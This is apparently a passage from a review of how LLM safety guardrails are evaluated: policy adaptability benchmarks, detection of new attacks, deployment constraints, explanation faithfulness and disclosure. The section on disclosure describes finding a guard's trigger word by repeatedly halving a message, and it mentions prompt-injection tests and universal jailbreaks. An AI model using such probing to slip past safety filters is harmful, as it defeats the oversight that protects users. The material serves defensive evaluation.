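A full tick can be just as unclear. With OpenGuardrails, each request can specify which categories of harm to look for and how sensitive the check should be. The bank could therefore turn off the check for political content, but it can't tell from the tick whether it could add a rule of its own, such as a ban on recommending particular shares. The sensitivity setting is also easy to get backwards. Wang and Li give 0.3 as an example of a "low" setting and 0.7 as a "high" one, but these are thresholds, so "low" flags more text than "high", and an administrator who chose "low" to reduce false alarms would get more of them.

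Some researchers would fill in the table differently. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, agree with Wang and Li that Qwen3Guard works from a fixed list of risks, but Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, list it among the guards that accept free-form policies at run time. These researchers may define accepting a policy differently, and a tick in the table doesn't show which definition was used.

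Feature tables also go out of date quickly. *OpenGuardrails* omits DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard from its table, though both accept policies written by the user and came out the same year as the paper. A buyer could wrongly take the last row to describe everything OpenAI offers. Each row should at least give a version number and the date it was checked.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, describe adaptability in words instead of ticks. They write that an operator can exempt categories in Llama Guard but must retrain it for structural changes, and that ShieldGemma allows changes to its prompt and threshold. These entries are still judgments by competitors, who describe their own method most generously, but the entries are specific enough for a reader to check and perhaps dispute. Dong and colleagues, for instance, hold that operators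 can adapt Llama Guard by defining different categories.

### Making a rating checkable

Ratings are easier to trust if the raters write down the criteria before they look at any product. "Follows new policies" could become three questions:

| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Can the operator turn off a category? | The same text, blocked before the change and allowed after it |
| Can the operator add a rule in its own words without retraining? | The rule, plus verdicts on 50 texts that break it and 50 similar texts that don't |
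| Can two simultaneous requests use different policies? | A log of both requests, with their policies and verdicts |

The second question also needs a pass mark, such as 40 correct verdicts out of 50 on each side. Without one, any language model with room for a policy in its prompt would get a yes. Raters should keep the evidence with their answer so that others can repeat the check on new versions.

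Two people should then rate every guardrail independently. Suppose they rate 40 guardrails on one question, and each says yes to 24:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 21 | 3 |
| First rater: no | 3 | 13 |

They agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each rater had handed out 24 yeses at random, both would say yes with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 and no with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, so they would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts this chance agreement:

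kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The estimate is rough because it's based on only 40 guardrails, and its 95% interval is about 0.46 to 0.92.

Kappa is most useful when nearly every guardrail gets a yes. Suppose each rater says yes to 37 of the 40 guardrails and they again agree on 34, all of them yeses. The agreement expected by chance is now 86%, so kappa is about −0.08. A report that gave only the 85% agreement would make this pair of raters look as reliable as the earlier pair.

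Raters often disagree because a criterion is unclear, so it helps to discuss the six disputed guardrails and rewrite the question before rating the next batch. If the possible answers are "no", "partial" and "yes", weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between "no" and "yes" as worse than one between adjacent answers.

A high kappa doesn't make the ratings right. Two raters who both copy their answers from the vendor's website will agree perfectly.

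### The same picture under different rules

Researchers have begun to test the ability to follow new policies directly. The obvious method is to keep some policies out of the training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues, who work at the American bank Capital One, set aside 20 categories of input before they generated any training policies for their guard, AdaGuard. They then tested it and other guards on the categories it had never seen. These are some of the F1 scores:

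| Guard | Reads a custom policy | F1 on held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 73.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | No | 77.5 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (low reasoning effort) | Yes | 86.7 |
| AdaGuard, when it decides whether to reason | Yes | 88.2 |

(The second column follows Kazemi Rad and colleagues' own grouping of the guards.)

WildGuard scored only two points below DynaGuard even though it didn't use the policies, probably because most of the texts that broke a policy were also harmful by general standards. A guard could flag those texts correctly without using the policy. Testing a guard on unseen policies is therefore not enough to show that it applies them.

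A stricter test keeps the content the same and changes the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for guards that check images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 test cases built from 265 images, and 262 of those images appear both in cases that should be allowed and in cases that should be blocked. For example, a nude figure in an anatomy lesson might be allowed under a policy for medical education but blocked under a policy for families.

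The labels are unusually easy to audit. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied the written rules to those facts, so if the correct answer changes between two cases with the same image, anyone can trace the change to a particular rule.

The Policy Shift Score groups cases by image and type of risk. Within each group, it pairs every case the guard should allow with every case it should block, and measures the share of pairs in which the guard gets both right. Suppose two policies allow an image and three block it, which makes six pairs. A guard that is right about both "allow" cases but only one "block" case gets two of the six pairs right and scores 33%, although 60% of its verdicts are correct. The final score is the average over all groups.

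| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.4's Policy Shift Score is 14 times as high. If only the yes-or-no verdict counted, a guard that guessed each verdict at random would score about 25%. GuardReasoner-VL scored 3.2%, which means it almost always gave the same answer under both policies. F1 doesn't show this because even a guard that blocks everything can have a fairly high F1.

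The researchers trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, on many pairs of this kind. When they removed the part of the training that pushes the two scores in a pair apart, the 7B model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Half of the benchmark uses policies from the same family as the training data, and the other half uses new ones. The 7B model's F1 was 86.8 on the familiar half and 67.0 on the new half, while its Policy Shift Score hardly changed. On the new half, people who did the task without seeing the answers were right 90% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model.

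Piao and colleagues use some policies that contradict common sense. Their benchmark applies five policies to the same images, and the share that counts as unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which bans pictures of couples embracing. That rule is unrealistic, but a guard that enforces it must be using the policy text, because a general standard of harm would allow those pictures. The most permissive policy is less informative, since a guard that allows everything gets a perfect result.

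Both benchmarks test images. A bank could apply the same method to text by collecting a few dozen customer messages and writing two policies that conflict on every message.

### Finding every broken rule

Real policies often contain many rules. The task in DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard, is to decide whether a conversation breaks any rule in a policy. Zhang, He and colleagues object that many of the benchmark's rules are ordinary instructions, such as "Never use emojis", and have little to do with safety.

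Their own benchmark, SafePyramid, tests whether a guard can name every rule that a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. At level 0, the guard can judge each rule separately. Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions. In the bank's case, a rule might forbid the assistant to reveal transfer limits, an exception might let verified customers hear their own, and a condition might withdraw that permission if the customer mentions being pressured by a caller. Level 2 rewrites the policy using an invented framework with its own vocabulary, so that a guard can't rely on prior knowledge of safety rules.

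These are the shares of conversations for which each model named exactly the right set of rules:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

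An exact match requires a correct judgment on every rule, so it gets harder as policies get longer. The average policy has 16.1 rules at level 0, 28.7 at level 1 and 33.0 at level 2. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently, its 54% exact-match rate at level 0 would imply an accuracy of about 96% per rule. The same accuracy would give exact-match rates of 33% at level 1 and 28% at level 2. GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% and 12.9%. Its drop at level 1 may therefore come mostly from the longer list of rules, while the individual rules at level 2 seem to be harder. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the same calculation predicts 18% at level 1, but it scored 2%, so the exceptions and conditions, or the longer text, must have made the rules harder for it to judge.

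Zhang, He and colleagues also report a score that allows small errors, averaged over four levels of strictness. For a conversation that breaks six rules, a model gets half credit if it misses one rule, wrongly adds one, or does both. GPT-5.5 averages 54.2%, the best of the ten general models they tested.

Gpt-oss-safeguard did much better at level 1 when it judged one rule at a time. This takes nearly 30 checks per conversation instead of one, and an operator would have to arrange the relevant parts of the policy for each check, as the testers did. The result is still useful for writing policies, because a small guard will probably follow short, self-contained rules better than a long document full of cross-references.

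The researchers excluded from scoring the cases in which a model refused to answer, which happened 7.9% of the time with GPT-5.5. In deployment, a bank would need a fallback for these cases. The researchers also used language models to write the conversations and policies and to vote on the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, but if even 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match only about 72% of the level 2 answers exactly.

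The bank may not need exact matches. If every violation leads to the same refusal, finding one broken rule out of six is enough. The full list matters if an auditor wants to know which rules the assistant broke, or if different rules have different consequences.

### Learning a new attack

Attacks can change while policies stay the same. Zizzo and colleagues at IBM trained four simple classifiers on attacks and harmless prompts, then tested them on new examples from the same sources and on examples from sources excluded from training. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published precision, recall and sample sizes.

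| Classifier | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | FPR, familiar sources | FPR, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |

DeBERTa's recall on unfamiliar attacks fell by only five points, but its false positive rate on unfamiliar harmless prompts rose about sevenfold. The random forest, a simple method that here uses only which words occur in a prompt, lost a third of its recall with no increase in false positives.

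These losses may not all be due to unfamiliarity. Llama Guard 2, which the researchers didn't train, also did worse on the second group of sources, with recall falling from 73.3% to 49.7%, while Granite Guardian's recall rose from 91.6% to 94.4%. The attacks in the two groups differ, and those in the second group are harder for some guards to detect for other reasons.

This test measures how well a guard copes with new attacks before anyone updates it. To measure learning, a tester would choose a type of attack the guard hasn't seen, record its recall, update it with a few examples and test it again on fresh attacks of the same type. One useful summary is the share of the lost ground that the guard regains:

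recovery = (recall after − recall before) / (recall on familiar attacks − recall before).

Suppose a guard catches 90% of familiar attacks but only 20% of a new type. After an update with five examples of the new type, it catches 76% of other attacks of that type. The update has recovered 56 of the 70 percentage points lost, or 80%. Repeating the test with one, five and 25 examples would show how many the guard needs to adapt.

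The tester also has to check what the update broke. A guard that learned to block every prompt containing a story would recover well from a role-play attack, but it would also block novelists' harmless prompts. The tester should therefore report the false positive rate and the recall on older attacks alongside the recovery, as well as the time from the first example to the working update, since attackers can use that gap. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that the random forest is suitable for continuous updating because it takes few resources to train. A weak guard that takes minutes to retrain could be a useful stopgap if a stronger one takes a week.

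The new attacks need to differ from the five examples in more than wording. If the tester only paraphrases the examples, a guard that has memorized them may seem to have learned the whole technique.

### Facts about deployment

Much of deployment flexibility can be established factually if the questions are precise enough. A bank adding a guardrail to an existing assistant, for example, first needs to know what access to the target model the guardrail requires. Some guardrails need only the model's input and output text, which Wang and colleagues call black-box access. Others, such as JBShield and GradSafe, need white-box access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

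Wang and colleagues ran their tests on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, because white-box guardrails don't work with closed models. GradSafe is one of these guardrails, so even good results for it don't help a bank that uses a closed model.

A guard's weights can be open or closed regardless of whether the model it checks is open. Open weights let the bank run the guard on its own machines, so customer messages don't have to leave its systems. The bank still has to read the licence, because public weights don't always come with permission for commercial use. "Open source" can refer to the code, the weights or the training data, so a table should specify which. Wang and Li release the models, datasets and deployment scripts for OpenGuardrails under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

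Hardware requirements are also factual, but the published numbers can be unclear. Wang and Li describe their guard as a model of 14 billion parameters compressed to 3.3 billion by quantization. Quantization normally stores each parameter in fewer bits without removing any. At four bits each, 14 billion parameters take 7 gigabytes, as much as 3.5 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits, so the 3.3 billion figure probably describes storage. Asking for memory in gigabytes avoids this confusion. Memory ranged from 91 megabytes to 26 gigabytes among the defences Zizzo and colleagues tested.

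Vendors often give the number of languages a guard supports, which for OpenGuardrails is 119. This is a claim about what the guard accepts, and its accuracy in any one language is another matter. Wang and Li tested guards on English prompts and on Chinese translations of the same test sets, with these F1 scores:

| Guard | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, Chinese | WildGuardTest, English | WildGuardTest, Chinese |
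|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails | 79.1 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 65.6 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 51.0 | 81.6 | 60.7 |

NemoGuard lost more than 20 points on both sets, while WildGuard lost five to seven. A tick for "multilingual" would not show whether a guardrail lost one point or 20.

A guard may also accept an input format without handling it well. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on the same safety cases in several formats, and it improved on more than agent logs. It gained 18 points of F1 over the guard it is based on for DynaBench and 61 for PolicyGuardBench, both tests of written policies, and lost only about a third of a point on ordinary prompts and responses.

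Specialized guards often did poorly outside their own format. PolicyGuard-4B did well on PolicyGuardBench but failed on agent logs, and AgentDoG, the best guard on agent logs, was weaker on written policies. The guards' confidence did not help identify these failures, because every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format.

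A bank could use their training method as a test by writing 100 safety cases, presenting each one as a message, a conversation and an agent log, and counting how many the guard judges correctly in all three formats. Separate F1 scores for each format can't show whether the guard fails on the same cases in every format.

### The work of fitting it in

Integration effort is harder to measure. Engineers can record the hours they need to install a guardrail and get it to pass a fixed set of tests, but the result depends on the engineers and their existing system. A comparison is fairer if the same team installs each guardrail in the same test system, in varying order so that the last one doesn't benefit from practice. Even then, another company with older software may need three times as long.

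International software quality standards offer some help. ISO/IEC 25010 defines adaptability as how well a product can be adapted to different or changing operating and usage environments, and its 2023 edition groups this with scalability, installability and replaceability under "flexibility". Its companion, ISO/IEC 25023, includes a measure of the share of tested functions that still work in a new environment. If 18 of a guardrail's 20 functions work after a move to the bank's own servers, the result is 90%. Another measure compares the actual installation time with the expected time. Both are usable for deployment if somebody lists the functions and sets the expected time in advance. They are less useful for judging whether a guard follows a new policy, because a guard can run perfectly on a new server and still fail to apply the text of its policy.

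Accounts from companies that have installed a guardrail can reveal problems that a checklist leaves out. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents within their intended jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't give medical advice. The guardrail's latency limit, below 100 milliseconds, ruled out models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, because requests took too long to travel to outside servers and back. A feature table would still have marked those models as "available through an API".

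Uber therefore compared open models on its own servers. Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests and typically took 95 milliseconds, but let through 15% of adversarial ones. The related Qwen3-VL-30B let through only 7%, but took 150 milliseconds and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Uber chose the first model to meet its latency limit, even though it let through about twice as many attacks.

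A language model drafts each agent's policy by reading the agent's code and listing the requests the agent should accept. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, checking real traffic without blocking anything, and Uber adds any legitimate requests that the list missed. Shadow mode is a sensible way to test any new guardrail because mistakes don't affect customers.

Pal and colleagues also measured what a change to the written policy is worth. They kept the guard model the same and tested it with different policies on about 2,200 labelled messages, using four invented agents for tasks such as banking and travel:

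| What the guard received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Messages wrongly let through |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 25.0% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 49.0% |
| A list of allowed requests | 83.3% | 9.9% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 4.7% |

(The last column is a share of all messages that the guard should have blocked, including attacks.)

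One round of edits to the wording halved the number of messages wrongly let through, with no retraining and no noticeable rise in false alarms. This is good evidence of adaptability, in the sense that the guard can follow a changed policy. The researchers chose which wording to fix by studying the guard's mistakes on the test, which could have inflated the result, so they also checked it on held-out messages.

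They based their choice of design on ratings of "operational complexity". Of the four designs they rated, only the one they adopted, a language model that reads the policy, was rated low. They explain that a design that compares messages with stored examples needs new examples for every agent, and that a specially trained classifier needs retraining when the agent changes. But they state no criteria for low, medium and high. Running a model with 30 billion parameters may be simple for Uber, which already has the servers and the staff, but it could be the hardest part of the project for a small bank. Counting the components to maintain and the hours needed for each policy change would let the bank make its own rating.

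## Transparency: explained decisions and disclosed systems

Reviewers who grade a guardrail's transparency as low, medium or high may be answering either of two questions. The bank's customer wants to know why the guardrail blocked the theatre scene. A regulator or researcher wants to know how the bank built and tested the guardrail and what it has changed since. A guardrail can do well on one question and badly on the other. A secret filter could give every user a clear reason, while a guard model with public weights and training data could return only the word "unsafe".

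### Five kinds of reason

Here is what different guards might return for the theatre scene:

| Form of explanation | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched rule | "Phone number found" | Whether the rule makes sense here |
| Score | 0.93 | What in the text raised the score |
| Hazard category | Fraud | Which part of the request counts as fraud |
| Highlighted words | "reset the password", "stranger's account" | Why these words are dangerous in a play |
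| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the script would work as a real scam | Whether the guard reached its verdict this way |

Only the matched rule fully explains the block. The other forms of explanation describe the output of a model whose workings are much harder to follow.

Some guards combine several forms of explanation. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt, then the best case for a harmful one, and then compares the two. It then returns a label and, if the prompt is unsafe, the words that made it unsafe. For the theatre scene, the first case might describe a playwright who needs realistic dialogue, and the second a fraudster who needs a script. A customer who wants to appeal may need only the flagged words, but the employee handling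 the appeal would probably want the full output.

### One mark for all of them

Wang and colleagues' table of guardrails marks each one as explainable or not. A guardrail qualifies if it gives interpretable insights into its judgments *or* clear rationales for them, which is a low bar. Perplexity filters, Llama Guard and X-Guard all qualify. A perplexity filter could show the bank's customer only that the message's perplexity was 40% above the limit, while Llama Guard names a hazard category and X-Guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

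The "no" ratings are no easier to interpret. OpenAI Moderation gets a "no", although it returns a probability for each of 11 kinds of harm, arguably more than the single category Llama Guard returns. Self Defense, in which the target model checks its own response, also gets a "no", yet the survey's text describes it as explaining its findings.

A buyer can't learn much from this column. A more useful one would list the forms of explanation each guardrail offers and whether it produces them before or after the verdict.

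### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Explanations are often both, but a guard model can write a convincing paragraph about fraud when only the word "password" triggered its verdict.

An explanation can be fluent and faithful even when the decision it explains is wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The assistant answers that it isn't. REALGUARD classified this response as harmless, and its explanation was that the response gave factual information without any negative implications. That explanation fluently supports the wrong verdict, but it could still be faithful if REALGUARD treated the answer as an ordinary fact. A faithful account of a bad decision helps an auditor find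 what needs fixing.

REALGUARD generates its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. A rationale that comes first can influence the verdict, but it doesn't always. Islam and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues on this point. In one version, the researchers arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

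To train a guard to explain its decisions, developers often give a larger model a prompt with the correct label and ask it to justify the label. Islam and colleagues object that this teaches the guard to defend a conclusion someone else has already reached. ARBITER's training texts came from a model that had to argue both sides without seeing the label. That seems a fairer way to produce reasoning, although the training also rewards ARBITER when its comparison favors the correct label. This reward may make the text and the verdict agree more often, but agreement doesn't show that the text caused the verdict.

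### Do the highlighted words matter?

The simplest test of highlighted words is to compare them with words that annotators marked. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, did this for ARBITER, for its faster successor LR-GUARD and for LEG, a lightweight guard from an earlier project by two of the same researchers. These F1 scores are for guards trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, a set they hadn't trained on:

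| Guard | F1, verdict | F1, highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| LEG, base | 66.7 | 33.8 |
| LEG, large | 67.5 | 38.1 |
| ARBITER | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| LR-GUARD | 73.8 | 62.2 |

ARBITER's verdicts scored six points higher than those of the larger LEG, but its highlighted words scored 25 points higher. A guard can therefore keep much of its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts while its explanations get far worse. A buyer who tested only the verdicts wouldn't notice. The annotations came from the LEG project, so another team might mark different words.

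This test measures plausibility, because it compares the guard's words with what annotators consider dangerous. To test faithfulness, a tester has to change the cited words and run the guard again. There are two common versions:

comprehensiveness = score of full text − score without the cited words

sufficiency gap = score of full text − score of the cited words alone.

If the guard relied on the cited words, removing them should lower the score a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. The cited words alone should also nearly reproduce the original score, so sufficiency, the drop in score when only those words are kept, should be low. Suppose the theatre request scores 0.93, and 0.30 without the cited words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.63. As a control, the tester should also remove the same number of other words from the original request. If the score then falls to 0.35, the guard may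 be reacting to damaged text.

The two criteria can disagree, and neither has to be mistaken. Suppose a request contains two dangerous phrases and the guard cites only the first. In one case either phrase is enough for a block, and in the other the guard blocks only if both are present:

| Text | Case 1: either phrase is enough | Case 2: the guard needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 0.95 | 0.95 |
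| Without the cited phrase | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Cited phrase alone | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.03 (poor) | 0.75 (good) |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.01 (good) | 0.80 (poor) |

In both cases the explanation is true but incomplete. A developer could call it faithful by reporting only the more favorable criterion, so a test should include both criteria.

Replacing words is often better than deleting them, because the text stays natural. If "a stranger's account" becomes "his own account" and the guard still blocks the scene, the original phrase probably wasn't decisive. Testers can check written rationales the same way. If they change a fact the rationale relies on, the verdict should change. If the verdict changes when they alter something the rationale doesn't mention, such as the character's nationality, the rationale left out a cause.

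Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the words it cites. They point out that most guards that reason in writing come without any such analysis.

LR-GUARD needs a different kind of test because it doesn't write out its reasoning before the verdict. It replaces ARBITER's three texts with 32 learned tokens, which it processes all at once. Islam and colleagues replaced the internal states at these tokens with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the correct answer when the two prompts had opposite labels, and more confident on average when they had the same label.

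This is good evidence that the states influence the verdict, but it doesn't show that LR-GUARD's explanations describe those states accurately. The part of LR-GUARD that writes the explanation also has access to the original prompt, so it might produce a reasonable text from the prompt alone. To test this, one could swap the states, generate the explanation again and see whether it changes with the verdict.

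### What the judges were asked

ARBITER, REALGUARD and LR-GUARD all used human judges to check the written reasoning. ARBITER writes its reasoning before the verdict, while the other two explain the verdict afterwards. The judges for those two answered rather different questions.

Liu and colleagues trained REALGUARD's separate explaining model on rationales that Qwen3.5-27B, a larger language model, had cut down to their essential sentences. The same Qwen model then judged the finished explanations. It accepted explanations that were broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgment, even if they were brief or incomplete. It rejected explanations that misrepresented the conversation, relied on the wrong evidence or were too vague. For the 8B guard, it accepted 87.7% of explanations.

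People then judged 386 explanations by the same criteria. On acceptability, they agreed with the Qwen model in 366 cases, or 94.8%. This figure measures agreement with the model, not how often people found the explanations acceptable. If the model also accepted 87.7% of these 386, people could have accepted between 82.5% and 92.9%, depending on which way the 20 disagreements went. The 94.8% is raw agreement, without kappa's correction for chance. Liu and colleagues don't state how many people took part or who they were.

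The second question was which safety label the explanation supported, and people and the Qwen model agreed on the answer 95.6% of the time. Both could read the conversation, so they may sometimes have worked out the label without much help from the explanation. Liu and colleagues scored the Qwen model's answers against the correct label, not REALGUARD's verdict. When REALGUARD is wrong, an explanation therefore scores well if it supports the correct label and so contradicts the decision it is supposed to explain.

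A further experiment shows how little acceptability says about faithfulness. Liu and colleagues varied what the explaining model received:

| Input to the explaining model | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Conversation and the 8B guard's internal states | 87.7% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% |
| The 8B guard's internal states only | 59.0% |

A model given REALGUARD's internal states wrote acceptable explanations only four points more often than a model without them. The internal states probably add something, but any competent reader of the conversation could have written most of what the judges approved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for review without being causally faithful.

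LR-GUARD can turn its hidden reasoning back into ARBITER's three texts on request. To test these reconstructions, one annotator examined 100 examples from WildGuardMix, half safe and half unsafe. The annotator judged, yes or no, whether each text kept the essential meaning of ARBITER's original, and whether the reconstructed comparison reached the same conclusion as LR-GUARD's verdict. Islam and colleagues report that each text kept its meaning in a high proportion of cases, with the harmful reading doing best, and that all three did so in a majority of examples. The comparison generally agreed with the verdict.

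With a single annotator, we can't tell how far the results depend on one person's idea of "the same meaning". A hundred examples also leave a wide margin of error. If the annotator said yes to 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%.

The first question also concerns ARBITER more than LR-GUARD, because a perfect reconstruction would show that LR-GUARD can reproduce what ARBITER wrote about the same prompt. LR-GUARD learned from ARBITER, so its reasons may well be similar, but they needn't be the same. Checking the conclusion against the verdict is closer to what an auditor needs, because a text that ends in "safe" can't explain a block.

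Neither the REALGUARD nor the LR-GUARD evaluation tested whether explanations help people understand the guard. One way to test this is to ask people to predict the guard's verdicts on slightly altered requests. Suppose people who have read the explanations predict 15 of 20 verdicts correctly, and people who haven't predict 11. The explanations would then seem to convey something about how the guard behaves, although a real study would need many more than 20 predictions.

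### Scoring what developers disclose

Reviewers usually measure disclosure about the system as a whole by counting published facts. The best-known example for AI in general is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. It scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclosed the sources of their training data. The ten developers in the first edition averaged 37 points. In 2024 the average was 58, but part of the rise may come from a change in procedure, because the researchers had started asking developers to submit reports instead of gathering the public information themselves.

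An index like this measures disclosure and not quality. A developer that published a false positive rate (FPR) of 40% would get the same point as one that published 0.4%. The choice of questions also matters a good deal, as a very short index for REALGUARD and LR-GUARD shows:

| Question | REALGUARD | LR-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did training start from? | GuardReasoner | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
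| Which data did it train on? | GuardReasonerTrain, 127,544 examples | AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix or ToxicChat |
| Which GPU produced the timings? | Not named | NVIDIA H100 |
| How many people judged the explanations? | Not stated | One |

LR-GUARD gets four points and REALGUARD two. LR-GUARD earns its last point for disclosing a weakness in the study. A disclosure index should reward this, but a reader who saw only the total might think that LR-GUARD's explanations had passed a better test. Liu and colleagues also print the exact instructions for their judges, which are very helpful for repeating the study but earn no points on this list.

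Documentation for commercial filters often focuses on what customers can configure. For instance, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure content filters has listed four main harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), severity levels for each, and a default setting that blocks medium severity and above. A bank could use this to decide which settings to change, but not to predict how many of its customers the filter would wrongly block.

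Disclosing changes to a filter is just as important. OpenAI has warned customers in its moderation guide that it updates the underlying model, so rules based on the scores may need recalibration. A threshold that gave the bank an FPR of 1% in March could give 2% in June, even if the bank changed nothing. A useful change log would give the date and version of each update, and recall and FPR on the same test set before and after.

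Some developers publish figures from live traffic, such as Anthropic's refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. These cards often report results for the model and its safeguards together, so the guardrail's own contribution is unclear.

### Does detail help attackers?

The main argument against openness is that attackers can also read what is disclosed. Wang and colleagues mention that greater interpretability might create new openings for attack. How serious this risk is depends on the level of detail disclosed.

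Suppose a single word in a 40-word message triggers the block. If the guard highlights the word, the attacker can replace it immediately. If the guard returns only a refusal, the attacker can still find the word in about six attempts by removing half the message, checking whether the block remains, and halving again. Hiding the word therefore protects the bank very little. It helps more if the verdict depends on several phrases together, or if the bank limits repeated attempts. Scores are riskier to reveal than a plain refusal, because an attacker who sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.81 knows that the last change brought the message closer to passing.

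A guardrail that writes text might also follow instructions hidden in the message it is checking. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails that use language models on 203 prompt injections from a public collection. None of the guardrails stopped checking safety to write something irrelevant, such as "hello world", though they were only modestly good at detecting the injections. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who knew how a particular guardrail was built could write injections aimed at it.

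That argument supports keeping designs secret as well as individual explanations. But security engineers have long advised assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. Secrecy also hasn't protected commercial models very well. FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two of them using only publicly documented techniques. Anyone can also download an open guard such as Llama Guard and test as many prompts as they like without risking a suspended account.

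Still, some details would clearly help attackers more than customers. A developer has no good reason to publish the nerve agent instructions in its training data, or a list of attacks that its guardrail currently misses.

The usual reply is that an auditor can see such details without publishing them. The developer would give the auditor a fixed version of the system, the thresholds, the change log and the ability to switch the guardrail off. The auditor could also check a random sample of blocked requests. If 60 out of 300 were harmful, the auditor would report a precision of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%. This would show the public that most blocks were mistakes while revealing almost nothing useful to attackers.

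The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the files to show later that they haven't changed. The hash is a short string that doesn't reveal the files' contents but is practically certain to change if anyone alters them. It can't prove that the company's servers are running those files, so the auditor would also need to make unannounced checks on the live system.

With private access, outsiders must trust the auditor instead of the developer. If the developer selects the blocked requests, pays for the audit and can veto the report, outsiders have little reason to believe the result. The auditor should therefore sample the blocked requests, keep the right to publish the error rates and state in the report what the developer refused to show.

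## Comparing guardrails on several measures at once

A buyer who tests several guardrails may find that one stops the most attacks, another is the fastest and a third wrongly flags the fewest harmless requests. A composite score combines these results into a single ranking. Wang and colleagues publish such a score for 13 guardrail versions in their Security-Efficiency-Utility (SEU) framework. The score combines attack success rate (ASR) and pass guardrail rate (PGR) for security, extra delay and GPU memory for efficiency, and false positive rate (FPR) for utility.

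### From five measurements to one score

The five measurements have different units, but lower is better for all of them. On each one, the best guardrail in the test gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the rest fall in between:

score = 1 − (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

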